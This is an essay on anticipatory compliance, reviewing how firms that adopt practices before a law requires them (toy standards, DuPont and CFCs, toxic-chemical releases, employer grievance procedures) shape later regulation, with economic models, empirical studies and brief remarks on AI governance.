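# Complying before the rules bind: how early adopters shape later regulation, and what this predicts for AI evaluation

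## What it means to comply early, and how influence can be recognised

Anticipatory compliance means adopting a practice before any law requires it, expecting that a rule is coming. Chemical makers, carmakers, drug companies and banks have all done it. More recently, so have frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Early adopters, the firms that take up a practice before most of their rivals and before they have to, often hope to avoid a law or to influence what it contains. It is hard to establish whether they do influence it, which parts they affect, and for how long.

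Early compliance is puzzling because restraint costs money, as the economist Thomas Lyon explained for pollution control in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). Under the usual theory, firms pollute until penalties make it too expensive. Under a more cynical theory, some firms welcome regulation because it burdens competitors more than themselves, which economists call raising rivals' costs. That does not explain voluntary restraint either, since a firm that wants the state to burden its rivals has no obvious reason to burden itself first. The same puzzle arises in the AI industry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, concludes that frontier developers have invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required, though they also define what safety means and judge their own results.

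Lyon thought voluntary restraint was profitable mostly because it gave firms a chance to influence regulation. Restraint can also lower costs or attract customers who prefer a cleaner product, but Lyon thought these effects were real but modest. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, worked with Dow Chemical on a plant in Michigan and cut toxic emissions by 37 percent while saving the company $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, and none took up the offer. This is one anecdote, and the 65 firms may have had their own reasons for declining, but it is some evidence against the idea that savings alone move firms to act.

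Firms respond to rules that do not yet exist. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) tracks some 43,000 rules that US federal agencies had under development at some point since 1995. Agencies dropped one in three, and the rest took 21 months on average to become final. Firms with more relevant proposals pending had higher overheads, lower profits and less capital investment, regardless of the burden of the rules already in force. Only some of this response can be early compliance, because overheads include lawyers and lobbyists, and a firm that postpones an investment is waiting to see what happens rather than moving first.

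### Early compliance and its neighbours

Anticipatory compliance differs from lobbying in that the firm changes its own conduct, and any effect on officials comes through that change. Firms often do both. *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (2023) found that banks awaiting Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, first turned to lobbying and strategic financial reporting, and changed their business models later. Only the later step could count as anticipatory compliance. If the final rule suited the banks, the reason might be their earlier lobbying rather than the changes to their business models.

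Preparing for a law that has already passed also differs from complying early, because by then the main duties are fixed. In the United States, for example, a voluntary standard called ASTM F963, published by the private standards body ASTM International, covered most toy hazards for years. According to Tenenbaum, a former chair of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an act of Congress turned the standard into federal law in February 2009, and independent testing of toys became compulsory in January 2012. A toy maker that hired an outside laboratory in 2005 would have been complying early, while one that did so in 2010 would have been preparing for a known duty.

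The line between early and late compliance is less clear when a statute leaves details to be settled later. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes, the European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn broad requirements into concrete obligations. A developer that settles on a testing method after the Act has passed can therefore still be early, if the standard that will decide how testing is done does not yet exist.

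A firm that changes its product only because customers will pay more for it is not anticipating a rule, so its conduct falls outside the definition. Such conduct can later come to fit the definition, as it did with organic food. Producers sold to willing buyers, but their trade association also campaigned for years for a federal standard on what may be sold as organic, and eventually won one.

Self-regulation is a broader term than early compliance. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, use it for any restraint that firms place on their own conduct, with examples ranging from stock exchanges and professional licensing to limits on advertising. Much of that has nothing to do with an expected law. "Anticipatory compliance" also has a second meaning in the economics of enforcement. Bose (1995), in *Anticipatory Compliance and Effective Regulatory Activity*, applied it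 to firms that obey an existing law because they foresee how violations would affect later inspections.

### Three aims

A firm that complies early may want to prevent a rule, to soften it, or to have its own practice written into it. Forestalling covers prevention and softening. (Economists usually call it "preemption", a word that American lawyers need for federal law overriding state law.)

Firms have been most open about the aim of preventing regulation. Lyon and Maxwell quote Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American home appliance makers' association in the 1970s, as saying that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". They also cite a 1995 newspaper report that six Wall Street securities firms had agreed to tighten controls on their derivatives business to head off legal restrictions. A firm with this aim has little reason to do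 more than is needed to avoid regulation. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) presents a model in which firms mostly disclose just enough to deter a disclosure law.

Softening means accepting that some rule will come and trying to make it lighter, later or narrower. *A signaling motive for self regulation in the shadow of coercion* proposes one mechanism in a formal model, where firms with high compliance costs restrain themselves early to secure lenient treatment later.

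Alcoa, the aluminium company, is an example of an early complier that wanted later rules to credit what it had already done. In 2003 the head of its energy division explained to a business summit why the company had decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. He said it mattered a great deal that any allocation of emissions permits take past progress into account. By then Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5 percent below a 1990 benchmark. Lyon, who reported the speech, remarked that the link between these cuts and Alcoa's political position was not hard to see.

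These aims conflict. An industry focused on prevention wants no new statute, whereas Alcoa needed one, because credit for past cuts is worth nothing until firms have to hold permits. Lyon associates prevention with whole industries acting together, and the pursuit of a favourable rule with single firms seeking an advantage over rivals. The distinction is useful but does not always hold over time. The toy standard substituted for a mandatory rule for years and then became the mandatory rule, so a practice that helps prevent legislation can later be written into law.

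Legal scholars have looked at the same conduct from the government's side. Solomon (2010), in *New Governance, Preemptive Self-Regulation, and the Blurring of Boundaries*, draws on the literature on "new governance", a family of approaches in which public officials and private parties share the work of making and applying rules. These approaches blur who regulates, when and how, which Solomon counts among their main strengths. The article's case studies present industry attempts to forestall regulation as openings, because officials can build on the restraint an industry has already offered. Solomon writes that a mixed regime "could" then emerge, combining public authority with private practice, and the article is partly a plea to policymakers to make better use of such openings. It corrects the economists' picture in one respect, since an attempt to forestall regulation need not end in either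 a victory for the industry or an ordinary statute.

### How a practice gets into a rule

Early compliance shapes regulation most directly when lawmakers copy a voluntary standard into law. After the 2007 recalls of millions of products, many of them toys imported from China, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The act turned the existing edition of ASTM F963, a voluntary standard that some toy makers already met, into federal law.

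A statute can also require regulators to defer to industry standards. Since 1981, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has had to rely on a voluntary standard, instead of issuing a mandatory rule, if the standard deals adequately with the hazard and firms are likely to comply with it substantially. The agency has issued few mandatory rules since. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), counted about 40 mandatory rules and bans under that act since 1972, most of them from before the 1981 change, although the agency oversees roughly 10,000 types of product. The compliance condition is weaker than it sounds. *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nobody routinely tracks compliance with voluntary standards, and that the belief in high compliance comes from industry participants.

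That belief is a small example of another route, officials' dependence on what firms know. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach summarises the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in a sufficiently complex field the regulated firms can in effect dictate terms, because the regulator cannot work out the consequences of a rule without them. Wallach doubts one of its assumptions, that firms fully understand the social costs of their own behaviour. That doubt is fair, but the regulator would still depend on the firms, even though they may be partly guessing.

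Firms may also help to draft the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that industry participation significantly shaped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In American product safety, influence also runs from the regulator to industry. CPSC staff send recommendations and technical help to the private committees whose standards the agency may later have to accept, so an "industry" standard can already contain the regulator's views. This blurring, which Solomon admires, makes it hard to tell whose views a standard reflects. Firms can even influence the law without drafting anything, when courts and regulators come to treat organisations' own practices as the meaning of the law. Scholars call this legal endogeneity.

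### Four tests of lasting influence

Early adopters have lasting influence when features of their practice appear in the binding rule because of that practice, and survive the rule's later revisions. A claim of this kind has to pass four tests:

- The practice came before the rule.
- The rule resembles the practice.
- Without the practice, the rule would have been different.
- The resemblance survives the next accident or revision.

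Passing all four does not show that anyone has been wronged. Wallach quotes Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition of regulatory capture, which requires an industry to turn regulation away from the public interest by its own intent and action. Influence can benefit the public, for instance when officials adopt a sound method that a firm developed first.

Whether a firm's practice came before a rule often depends on a date earlier than that of the law. American agencies usually publish a draft first, and Chang and colleagues found that the rules which survive spend nearly two years in preparation. A firm that adopts a practice during that time may have copied it from the draft, in which case the final rule will match the practice even though the firm didn't influence it. Copying is especially easy to mistake for influence in anticipatory compliance, where the firm is by definition acting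 on a guess about what officials will want. The order also has to be checked clause by clause. Parts of ASTM F963, for example, restated existing federal requirements, and the CPSC leaves those parts out when it applies the standard as law.

It is easy to show that a rule resembles what an industry wanted, but this proves little about the industry's influence. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) complain that several generations of research have matched agency decisions to the wishes of industry, while few studies could exclude other explanations. Officials may have weighed the industry's interests legitimately, or the public interest may have coincided with them. Such a match can also mislead, as it did when the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band in 1927. Later writers took the decision as a favour to established broadcasters who wanted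 to keep competitors out. Wallach relates that Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found that radio engineers opposed expansion because they feared interference, manufacturers because existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs because they would lose frequencies. The broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

Shared experts and shared events can also make it look as if an early standard influenced a later rule when it didn't. The committee behind the toy standard includes academics, consumer groups and government staff as well as companies, according to ASTM International's *Safer Children's Toys*. If Congress had asked the CPSC to start from scratch in 2008, the agency might well have consulted many of the same people and set similar limits on sharp edges and choking hazards. A scandal can also push a firm and a regulator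 towards the same obvious remedy within months, without either following the other.

Whether early compliance shaped a rule therefore depends on what the rule would have been without it, which nobody can observe. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese makes the same point about lobbying in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review. Lobbying can be seen, but finding its influence means comparing the actual rule with the one that would have been written if the firms had kept quiet. Some evidence can still help, such as drafts from before and after officials learned of a practice, or the rules of another country where no firm had moved early. Arbitrary details help most. Any competent regulator might require that toys not be a choking hazard, but an odd threshold or a peculiar set of categories that appears first in a company document and then in a statute is unlikely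 to have two independent origins. Influence is hardest to detect when early compliance prevents a rule from being written, because there is no text to compare.

The last test is whether influence lasts beyond a rule's first edition. The 2007 recalls put the toy standard to this test, with mixed results. Congress kept the standard's technical content but made compliance mandatory. It also required independent testing by accredited laboratories, so the industry could no longer vouch for itself. The content has lasted since then. The 2008 act set out a procedure by which revisions of the private standard can become law, and the CPSC was still using it some fifteen years later in *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024). That arrangement benefits the current members of the ASTM committee, who may or may not include the firms that met the standard first.

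## Economic models of why firms move before the law

Economists have modelled firms that act early to prevent a rule, to soften one, or to bring one about. These models reduce an industry to a few players and choices, so they describe no real case well, but they show what must be true for early compliance to be profitable. They differ on the basic question of whether the first firms to move are those that can comply cheaply or those that can't.

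### Forestalling as a three-stage game

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) models forestalling as a game between identical polluting firms and identical consumers, who buy the firms' product but dislike the pollution.

In the first stage, firms decide how much pollution, if any, to cut voluntarily. The choice has to be irreversible, because a promise that a firm could drop later would not change what anyone else does. A firm might, for example, build the cleaner process into its plant or sell an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest.

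In the second stage, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. Entering has a fixed cost, because people must find out what the pollution does to them and which remedies would work, and then agree on a strategy. If they enter, both sides spend on lobbying, and the amount of abatement (pollution cutting) the government requires depends on what each side spent. Each extra dollar of lobbying has less effect than the one before. In the third stage, firms choose how much to produce and sell, and their costs rise with the total abatement they have to carry out.

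The way to solve such a game is to start from the end. Firms know that more abatement will lower their profits in the market, so they will resist it in politics. Consumers know how a political fight would turn out, and they stay out of it if

U(V) ≥ U(Z(V)) − m(V) − f

Here V is voluntary abatement, U is what a consumer gains from a given level of abatement after allowing for higher prices, and Z(V) is total abatement after a fight. The consumer spends m(V) on lobbying, and f is her share of the cost of organising. In the first stage, firms find the smallest V that satisfies this condition and choose it if it costs them less than abating nothing voluntarily and fighting.

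Firms can forestall a law because lobbying for one is expensive. Voluntary abatement is worth more to the public than the same amount won by lobbying, so firms can offer less than a law would require and the public will still accept it. The disclosure model of Suijs and Wielhouwer uses the same logic, except that a regulator decides whether to act.

An established firm normally keeps competitors out of a market by making entry less attractive. But in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary abatement makes political entry more attractive, because consumers who enter would build on what the firms have already done. It still deters entry because it makes staying out more attractive by a larger amount.

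### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model by fixing the result of a political fight in advance. Suppose each unit of abatement is worth 10 to the public and costs firms 6. A fight yields 8 units plus half of any voluntary amount V, and firms spend 10 on lobbying. The public's only political expense is organising.

Suppose organising costs the public 60. If firms do nothing, the public fights and wins 8 units of abatement, worth 80, which leaves it with 20. The firms pay 58, of which 48 is for abatement and 10 for lobbying. If the firms instead abate 4 units voluntarily, the public gets 40 without fighting. Fighting would raise the total to 10 units, worth 100, but the public would still have only 40 after paying to organise, so it has no reason to fight. The firms pay 24 instead of 58 and the public gets 40 instead of 20, though abatement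 is half what the law would have brought.

The result changes a great deal with the cost of organising:

| Cost of organising | Voluntary units needed to keep the public out | What happens | Total abatement | Firms pay | Public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12 | Fight | 8 | 58 | 60 |
| 30 | 10 | Fight | 8 | 58 | 50 |
| 35 | 9 | Firms forestall | 9 | 54 | 90 |
| 60 | 4 | Firms forestall | 4 | 24 | 40 |
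| 80 or more | 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When organising costs the public 20, firms would have to cut 12 units to keep it out, at a cost of 72. That is more than they lose in a fight, so they do not forestall. When organising costs 80 or more, the public never fights, so firms face no threat and do nothing. Firms forestall only when the cost is between about 32 and 80. Near the bottom of that range, they cut slightly more than the law would have required, because doing so saves them the cost of lobbying.

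Maxwell and colleagues concluded from this pattern that making it cheaper for the public to take part can turn inaction into voluntary restraint, but that too much help can push firms to abandon restraint and fight instead. Some American states provide such help by paying for offices that represent consumers in utility rate cases. In the table, the public is much worse off when organising costs 30 than when it costs 35. The size of that drop comes from the invented numbers, but a similar drop can occur in the full model.

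### When the public gains

Maxwell and colleagues proved that if firms forestall regulation, both sides end up better off than if firms had done nothing voluntarily and the public had fought for it. Firms gain because they would not have acted otherwise. The public gains only if voluntary abatement does not weaken its position so much that a later fight would leave it with less abatement in total.

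Formally, the condition is that lobbying by one side has little effect on how well an extra dollar of lobbying works for the other. Voluntary abatement then makes consumers less eager to push for further cuts and firms more eager to resist them, because those cuts have become more expensive. Mandatory abatement falls by less than voluntary abatement has risen, so total abatement rises.

Much depends on this condition, as changing the illustration shows. If the organising cost stayed at 60 but a fight always ended with 8 units in total, whatever firms had done beforehand, firms could keep the public from organising with 2 units. The public would get 20, exactly what a fight would have given it. If voluntary action also made voters and officials complacent, so that each voluntary unit lowered the total after a fight by half a unit, firms would need to offer only about 1.3 units. The public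 would then get about 13, less than if firms had never acted. Political scientists have since used survey experiments to study whether voluntary action makes people complacent.

Even when the condition holds and forestalling leaves society better off, it can move abatement further from the level that would be best for society. According to Maxwell and colleagues, a political fight already brings too little abatement. Consumers outnumber firms, so each of them is more tempted to leave the lobbying to others, and diminishing returns hurt the side that spends more. In the example with an organising cost of 60, forestalling reduces abatement by another 4 units, each of which would have brought a net benefit of 4, so society loses 16. But it also saves 70 in political costs, so the whole gain comes from avoiding the fight. The result is less reassuring if political campaigns have benefits of their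 own, such as producing inspections or informing the public.

The game is also played only once. If the public decides to stay out, it never returns, whereas real campaigners can come back after the next accident. In *Regulation*, Lyon treated this ability to return as a further reason for optimism, since citizens dissatisfied with voluntary measures still have the political resources they saved and can build on what industry has done. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the model and assumes that those resources remain available, when a campaign that disbands may have to organise all over again.

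Firms also face a free-rider problem. If an industry's voluntary abatement is enough to keep the public from organising for regulation, each firm would prefer that its rivals do the abating. Maxwell and colleagues found that some forestalling survives without coordination, though over a narrower range of organising costs, because when the required abatement is small, each firm can see that the effort will fail if it drops out. They concluded that antitrust authorities should let an industry agree on pollution limits, provided the condition about lobbying holds. Trade associations are an obvious place for such agreements, and American chemical makers used theirs to make the Responsible Care programme compulsory for members.

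### Toxic chemicals in the American states

If the model is right, firms should pollute less where a rule looks more likely. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on 17 toxic chemicals that they say were not yet regulated. Releases of these chemicals in the United States fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The data come from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register created under a 1986 law that required manufacturers to report their releases.

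For each state and year, the economists divided releases of the 17 chemicals by the value of goods shipped from the seven industries that released most of them. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of members of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents. Members care about pollution and are already organised, so the public should be able to enter politics more easily in states with many of them.

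Comparing the two figures directly would be misleading because pollution can also affect membership. For instance, people who care about the environment may prefer to live in clean states. The study therefore used two-stage least squares. It first predicted membership from other facts about each state, including education levels and the Republican vote in 1988, and then related releases to the predicted membership.

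One additional member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate 0.018 lower, or about 5 percent of the average rate of 0.357. An increase of that size would be a large change in membership, since the average state had only 2.2 members per thousand. The estimate is just statistically significant at the usual level (t = −2.06). In a second regression, states with more members also made larger cuts over the period.

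Other things equal, the release rate fell by 0.033 every year, nearly twice the effect of an extra member per thousand. Maxwell and colleagues thought the register might explain part of this trend, because it made information easier for campaigners to get and so made regulation more likely everywhere. But there are no figures from before 1987 for comparison, and improving technology would have produced a similar trend.

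The method works only if education and voting affect releases solely through membership in environmental groups, which is hard to believe. A state with many graduates may have cleaner factories, or officials who enforce existing laws more strictly.

Maxwell and colleagues pointed out that release rates became more alike across the states, except in Montana, where they did not fall. They thought campaigners could now pose a threat in most states, while the public was still shut out of politics in Montana, which the Anaconda Copper company had dominated for decades. A single state is weak evidence for this explanation. The convergence elsewhere is weak evidence too, since the gaps between states would narrow even if every state cut its releases by the same percentage.

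The study's other evidence comes from the 33/50 Program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in 1991. It asked firms to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of the 17 fell 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other chemicals on the register fell 22 percent. Maxwell and colleagues suggested that the programme may have signalled a greater threat of federal rules.

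Lyon's later work makes that interpretation harder to accept. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) presents a model in which governments may turn to voluntary programmes, a weak tool, when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. Lyon wrote in *Regulation* in 2003 that such programmes in the United States tend to appear where there is no regulatory threat. If so, the 33/50 Program may have been a sign that firms faced little threat of regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) studied why firms joined the programme and list other possible motives for voluntary cuts, including fewer inspections, protection from future liability and avoiding boycotts.

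Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that companies on the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out, and that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their releases more than others in their industry. The register probably put pressure on firms, though it is much less certain that the pressure worked through the threat of a law. Investors may have feared new rules, but they may equally have feared lawsuits or embarrassment.

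### Early action as a signal

In the forestalling model, everyone knows what abatement costs. In practice, regulators usually don't, and firms usually know more than regulators do. Early compliance can then act as a signal that reveals a firm's hidden compliance costs. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about what it reveals.

In Anthony Heyes's 2005 model, *A signaling motive for self regulation in the shadow of coercion*, high-cost firms act early in the hope of leniency. Early action costs these firms the most, so the signal works only if leniency is worth enough to a high-cost firm that it will act early when a low-cost firm would not. Heyes also found that the firms that act early may perform worse once regulation arrives, in which case their early conduct would be a poor guide to their conduct under the rule.

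*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains why a low-cost firm might move first to bring about a strict rule. In the model, two firms know whether a clean technology is cheap or expensive, but the government, which cares about the public interest, does not. One firm has an advantage in using the technology, perhaps because it owns the necessary patents. If this firm adopts the technology before it has to, the government may conclude that compliance is cheap and require it of both firms. The firm wants this rule because it would raise its rival's costs more than its own.

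This requires several conditions. The firm with the advantage must profit from the mandate even when the clean technology is expensive. It would therefore say compliance is cheap whether or not that were true, so simply announcing it is not enough. The government must want a mandate only if compliance is cheap, and must start out doubtful enough that it would not act without new evidence. Profits after the rule must matter enough to repay the cost of moving early.

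Denicolò gives a numerical example, rescaled here so that each firm's profit is 100 without any rule. If the clean technology is cheap, a mandate raises the stronger firm's profit to 156 and cuts its rival's to 25. If it is expensive, the stronger firm's profit rises to 127 and the rival's falls to 14. In the cheap case, adopting early costs the stronger firm nothing, so it always adopts early. In the expensive case, adopting early while the rival does not cuts the stronger firm's profit to 56. Giving up 44 now to gain 27 later from the mandate is worthwhile only if the later period counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the earlier one, for instance because it lasts longer.

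Below that point the signal is reliable, because only a firm with cheap compliance sends it. Above it, a firm facing high costs will sometimes pretend otherwise. Suppose the government thinks there is a probability p that compliance is cheap, and a firm with expensive compliance adopts early a fraction x of the time. After seeing early adoption, the government should put the probability at

p / (p + x(1 − p))

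For example, with p at 20 percent and x at one quarter, the probability rises only to 50 percent. The government may then impose a mandate that does more harm than good. Denicolò calls this "over-overcompliance". Lyon had argued in *Regulation* that signalling helps society if officials weigh the environment, profits and prices even-handedly, and that the danger comes from officials who favour particular firms. But in Denicolò's model, even a well-meaning government can impose a harmful mandate.

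Firms with low compliance costs may also prefer to do no more than the rest of their industry before a law passes. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, consider regulators who can decide how strictly to treat each firm. According to a summary by the Erb Institute, where Lyon is on the faculty, these regulators can, for example, vary inspections and fines or grant waivers to firms that would struggle to comply. A low-cost firm that takes strong voluntary measures does more to prevent a law, but if the law passes anyway, the firm has shown that it can comply easily, and the regulator may demand more of it than of others. A firm that only matches its industry runs a somewhat higher risk of regulation but can still seek lenient treatment.

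The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how a future rule would treat different firms. If officials adjust their demands to each firm, high-cost firms have reason to reveal their costs and low-cost firms have reason to hide theirs. If one rule binds every firm, a low-cost firm may want to show what it can do, because the rule will hurt its rivals more. Denicolò's model is the only one of these in which early practice becomes a general legal requirement, but it allows only two technologies and an all-or-nothing rule, so it cannot be used to predict which features of a firm's practice would be included in a more detailed law.

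It can be hard to tell forestalling from signalling. If a stricter rule follows early action, the firm could have been signalling, or it could have tried to forestall the rule and failed, or it could have partly succeeded and the rule would otherwise have been stricter still. Denicolò suggests looking at what firms say they want. A firm trying to forestall would prefer no new rule, while a firm sending a signal may lobby for one.

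### Raising rivals' costs, and the case of DuPont

A firm can use regulation to raise its rivals' costs without restraining itself first. In the late 1970s, eastern American producers of high-sulphur coal joined environmentalists in backing a requirement that all new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. The eastern producers did not have to change their own coal. Lyon noted in *Regulation* that the requirement applied even to stations burning cleaner western coal, and so took away much of that coal's advantage.

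Forestalling models often leave out a firm's motive to disadvantage its rivals. Maxwell and colleagues assume that all firms are identical and that no new ones can enter, so no firm can hurt a rival more than itself. Signalling models include this motive and give the firm a reason to go first, because officials may trust what a company has done more than what its lobbyists tell them.

The oil company Arco fits this account fairly well. It developed a cleaner petrol called EC-X in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to use it as the basis for the state's 1996 fuel standards. Denicolò, drawing on a case study by Brown (2005), reports that the industry association strongly opposed the new fuel rules while Arco, the largest firm, supported them. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, so Arco may well have gained at its rivals' expense.

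Lyon's example is DuPont, the American chemical company that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. By the 1970s its patents had expired and CFCs earned thin margins, although DuPont was still the largest producer. From 1974, scientists found growing evidence that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production by 1999. After further evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs entirely by 1999 and sped up its research into substitutes. In June 1990, governments amended the Protocol to end production by 2000.

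In Lyon's reading, DuPont showed regulators that replacing CFCs was feasible and cheaper than they had thought. DuPont was well ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes, so it gained more than anyone from a faster switch to new, higher-margin products. Lyon adds that many people credited DuPont's pledge with prompting the stricter rule.

The order of events supports only part of this. DuPont's pledge cannot have caused the 1987 agreement, which came first. The pledge did come before the 1990 amendment, and the two deadlines are only a year apart. But governments and DuPont both saw the new evidence of March 1988, which could have led them to the same conclusion. Lyon's article includes no drafts or negotiating records that would show what governments would have agreed to without the pledge. Many people credited DuPont at the time, but their belief is weaker evidence than such records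 would be.

According to Denicolò, DuPont had broken with an alliance of CFC producers by the mid-1980s and begun to lobby for tighter controls. This strengthens the case that DuPont wanted regulation, but makes it harder to tell whether its example or its lobbying influenced the rules. Denicolò's account does not independently support Lyon's, because it relies on a book that Lyon wrote with Maxwell.

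The pledge also fits Denicolò's model imperfectly. In the model, a signal is believable because the firm bears the cost of the clean technology before any rule exists. DuPont promised in 1988 to stop production within eleven years, but an international agreement already required it to halve production by the same date. Its spending on substitutes was a more convincing signal because the company bore that cost immediately.

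DuPont stood to gain from tighter controls, and it may well have made governments more confident that a full phase-out was practical. If it influenced the Protocol, it affected how far the cuts went, since the basic approach, an international limit on production with a deadline, was in place before DuPont made its offer.

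## How company practice changes what officials, courts and the public demand

In Maxwell and colleagues' forestalling model, people stay out of politics because a fight is not worth it, and voluntary action does not change what they want. But voluntary action may also reduce demand for a rule directly, if people who hear of it decide that government no longer needs to act. After a law passes, company practice can affect what it requires, because judges must decide what counts as compliance and may look to what companies already do.

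### Voluntary action and the demand for rules

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often press for environmental rules. The experiments covered six environmental issues, and Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped reach the activists. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), scholars had generally not asked whether companies' own restraint changes what voters want, and these experiments were a notable exception.

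Malhotra (2019) described the procedure in a summary for general readers. Respondents first said whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then heard about voluntary measures companies might take, and answered again. The researchers varied the depth of the voluntary measure (packaging would contain 70 or 30 percent recycled material) and its breadth (all companies or half of them would take part).

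Fairly modest voluntary measures made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and breadth mattered more than depth. The researchers also ran simulations to see what this might mean in politics. Without voluntary measures, the side favouring regulation dominated in 68 percent of simulated cases. That figure fell to 4 percent if the whole industry took deep measures, and to 16 percent if the whole industry took shallow ones, so the shallow scheme achieved about four fifths of the reduction. Deep measures by only part of an industry seem to have made little difference. (Malhotra's summary has "deep and shallow" at this point, presumably a slip for "deep and narrow".)

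The fall from 68 to 16 percent does not measure how many people changed their minds. Individual support may have changed much less, because a small shift can turn a majority into a minority where opinion is closely divided.

Environmental results alone do not explain why breadth matters so much. Suppose all the companies in an industry are the same size. If half of them use 70 percent recycled material, the industry average is at least 35 percent, which is higher than if every company uses 30 percent. People who cared only about the total amount of recycled material would therefore find the half-industry scheme more reassuring. Malhotra suggested that people may see an industry-wide scheme as a true substitute for public regulation. They may also think, reasonably, that only a law can reach companies that refuse to join a voluntary scheme.

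JUUL, an e-cigarette maker, restricted shop sales of its sweet and fruity flavours, which Malhotra interprets as an attempt to prevent a ban on all flavours or on all shop sales. If the experiments are a good guide, a step like this reduces demand for a law much more when rivals take it too. An industry association can arrange that, even with an undemanding standard. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective, which makes it more important for outside bodies to audit companies and publish what they find. Forestalling regulation can still leave society better off by saving political costs, but *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that this benefit depends on firms making a genuine effort.

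A survey can't show whether a law would have passed. The respondents heard about the voluntary measure from a neutral source, whereas in a real dispute campaigners would call it inadequate and many voters would never hear of it. They also answered soon after hearing about it, and their opinions might have drifted back by the next election. Officials who tell a researcher they favour a lighter rule still have to deal with colleagues, lobbyists and future accidents.

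People who are asked the same question twice may guess that the researchers expect the new information to matter and change their answers to oblige, which would inflate the overall effect. This should affect the comparison between broad and narrow schemes less, since both groups answered twice, so the finding about breadth is more reliable.

The experiments also concerned rules stricter than what firms had offered. Voluntary action could instead increase support for a law that only required what firms already do. A voter who learns that most packaging already contains recycled material may conclude that a legal minimum would be cheap, much as the government does in Denicolò's signalling model.

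### From a vague statute to a grievance procedure

Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at Berkeley, developed the theory of legal endogeneity largely from American employment law. The process it describes can begin wherever a statute imposes a duty without saying how to meet it, as some recent AI statutes do.

Edelman's main example begins with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by employers. Neither this act nor the other federal statutes on equal employment required any particular procedure, so employers who wanted to show that they took the law seriously had to devise their own measures. They set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and they made ordinary personnel decisions more formal, for example by giving warnings in a fixed order before dismissing someone. Over the next few decades, these structures became a normal part of large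 organisations.

Lawyers helped give the structures legal weight. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how employment lawyers reassured clients that such structures would protect them from liability, then made the same argument to judges. Some employees and the lawyers they consulted came to believe it too.

Federal judges were receptive to employers' formal procedures. Most had held leading positions in organisations and had represented large ones as lawyers. Courts also tended to presume that discrimination was abnormal. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court reasoned that people, especially in business, seldom act without some reason. A judge who starts from that presumption will look for signs that an employer is rational and fair, and a formal procedure looks like one. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue in *When organizations rule* (2011)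 that structures such as grievance procedures became symbols of compliance in this way, first inside organisations and later in the courts.

Employers had commonly used grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies for years, although no statute required them. In 1998 two Supreme Court decisions brought this practice into the law by making the procedures and policies formally relevant to claims about a hostile workplace.

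The people in this process can influence the law without planning to. The employer wants to avoid lawsuits, the lawyer wants to reassure a client, and the judge is looking for evidence of why a manager made a decision, which nobody can observe directly.

### How often judges defer

Edelman and Krieger's team tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth case from about 51,000 opinions in a legal database under the relevant civil rights statutes, and replaced cases that did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim. Trained law students read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 types of structure, from grievance procedures to employee handbooks.

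They looked for deference in a narrow sense. A judge defers by treating a structure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, either without examining whether the structure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not. A judge who examines a structure even briefly and approves it has not deferred.

Krieger and colleagues give the example of a 1984 appeal involving a hospital that had dismissed an employee in what it called a reduction in force. The lower court had found race discrimination, but the appeals court reversed that finding, partly because the employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The appeals court also did not ask whether there had been a real reduction in force, although the hospital had dismissed nobody else.

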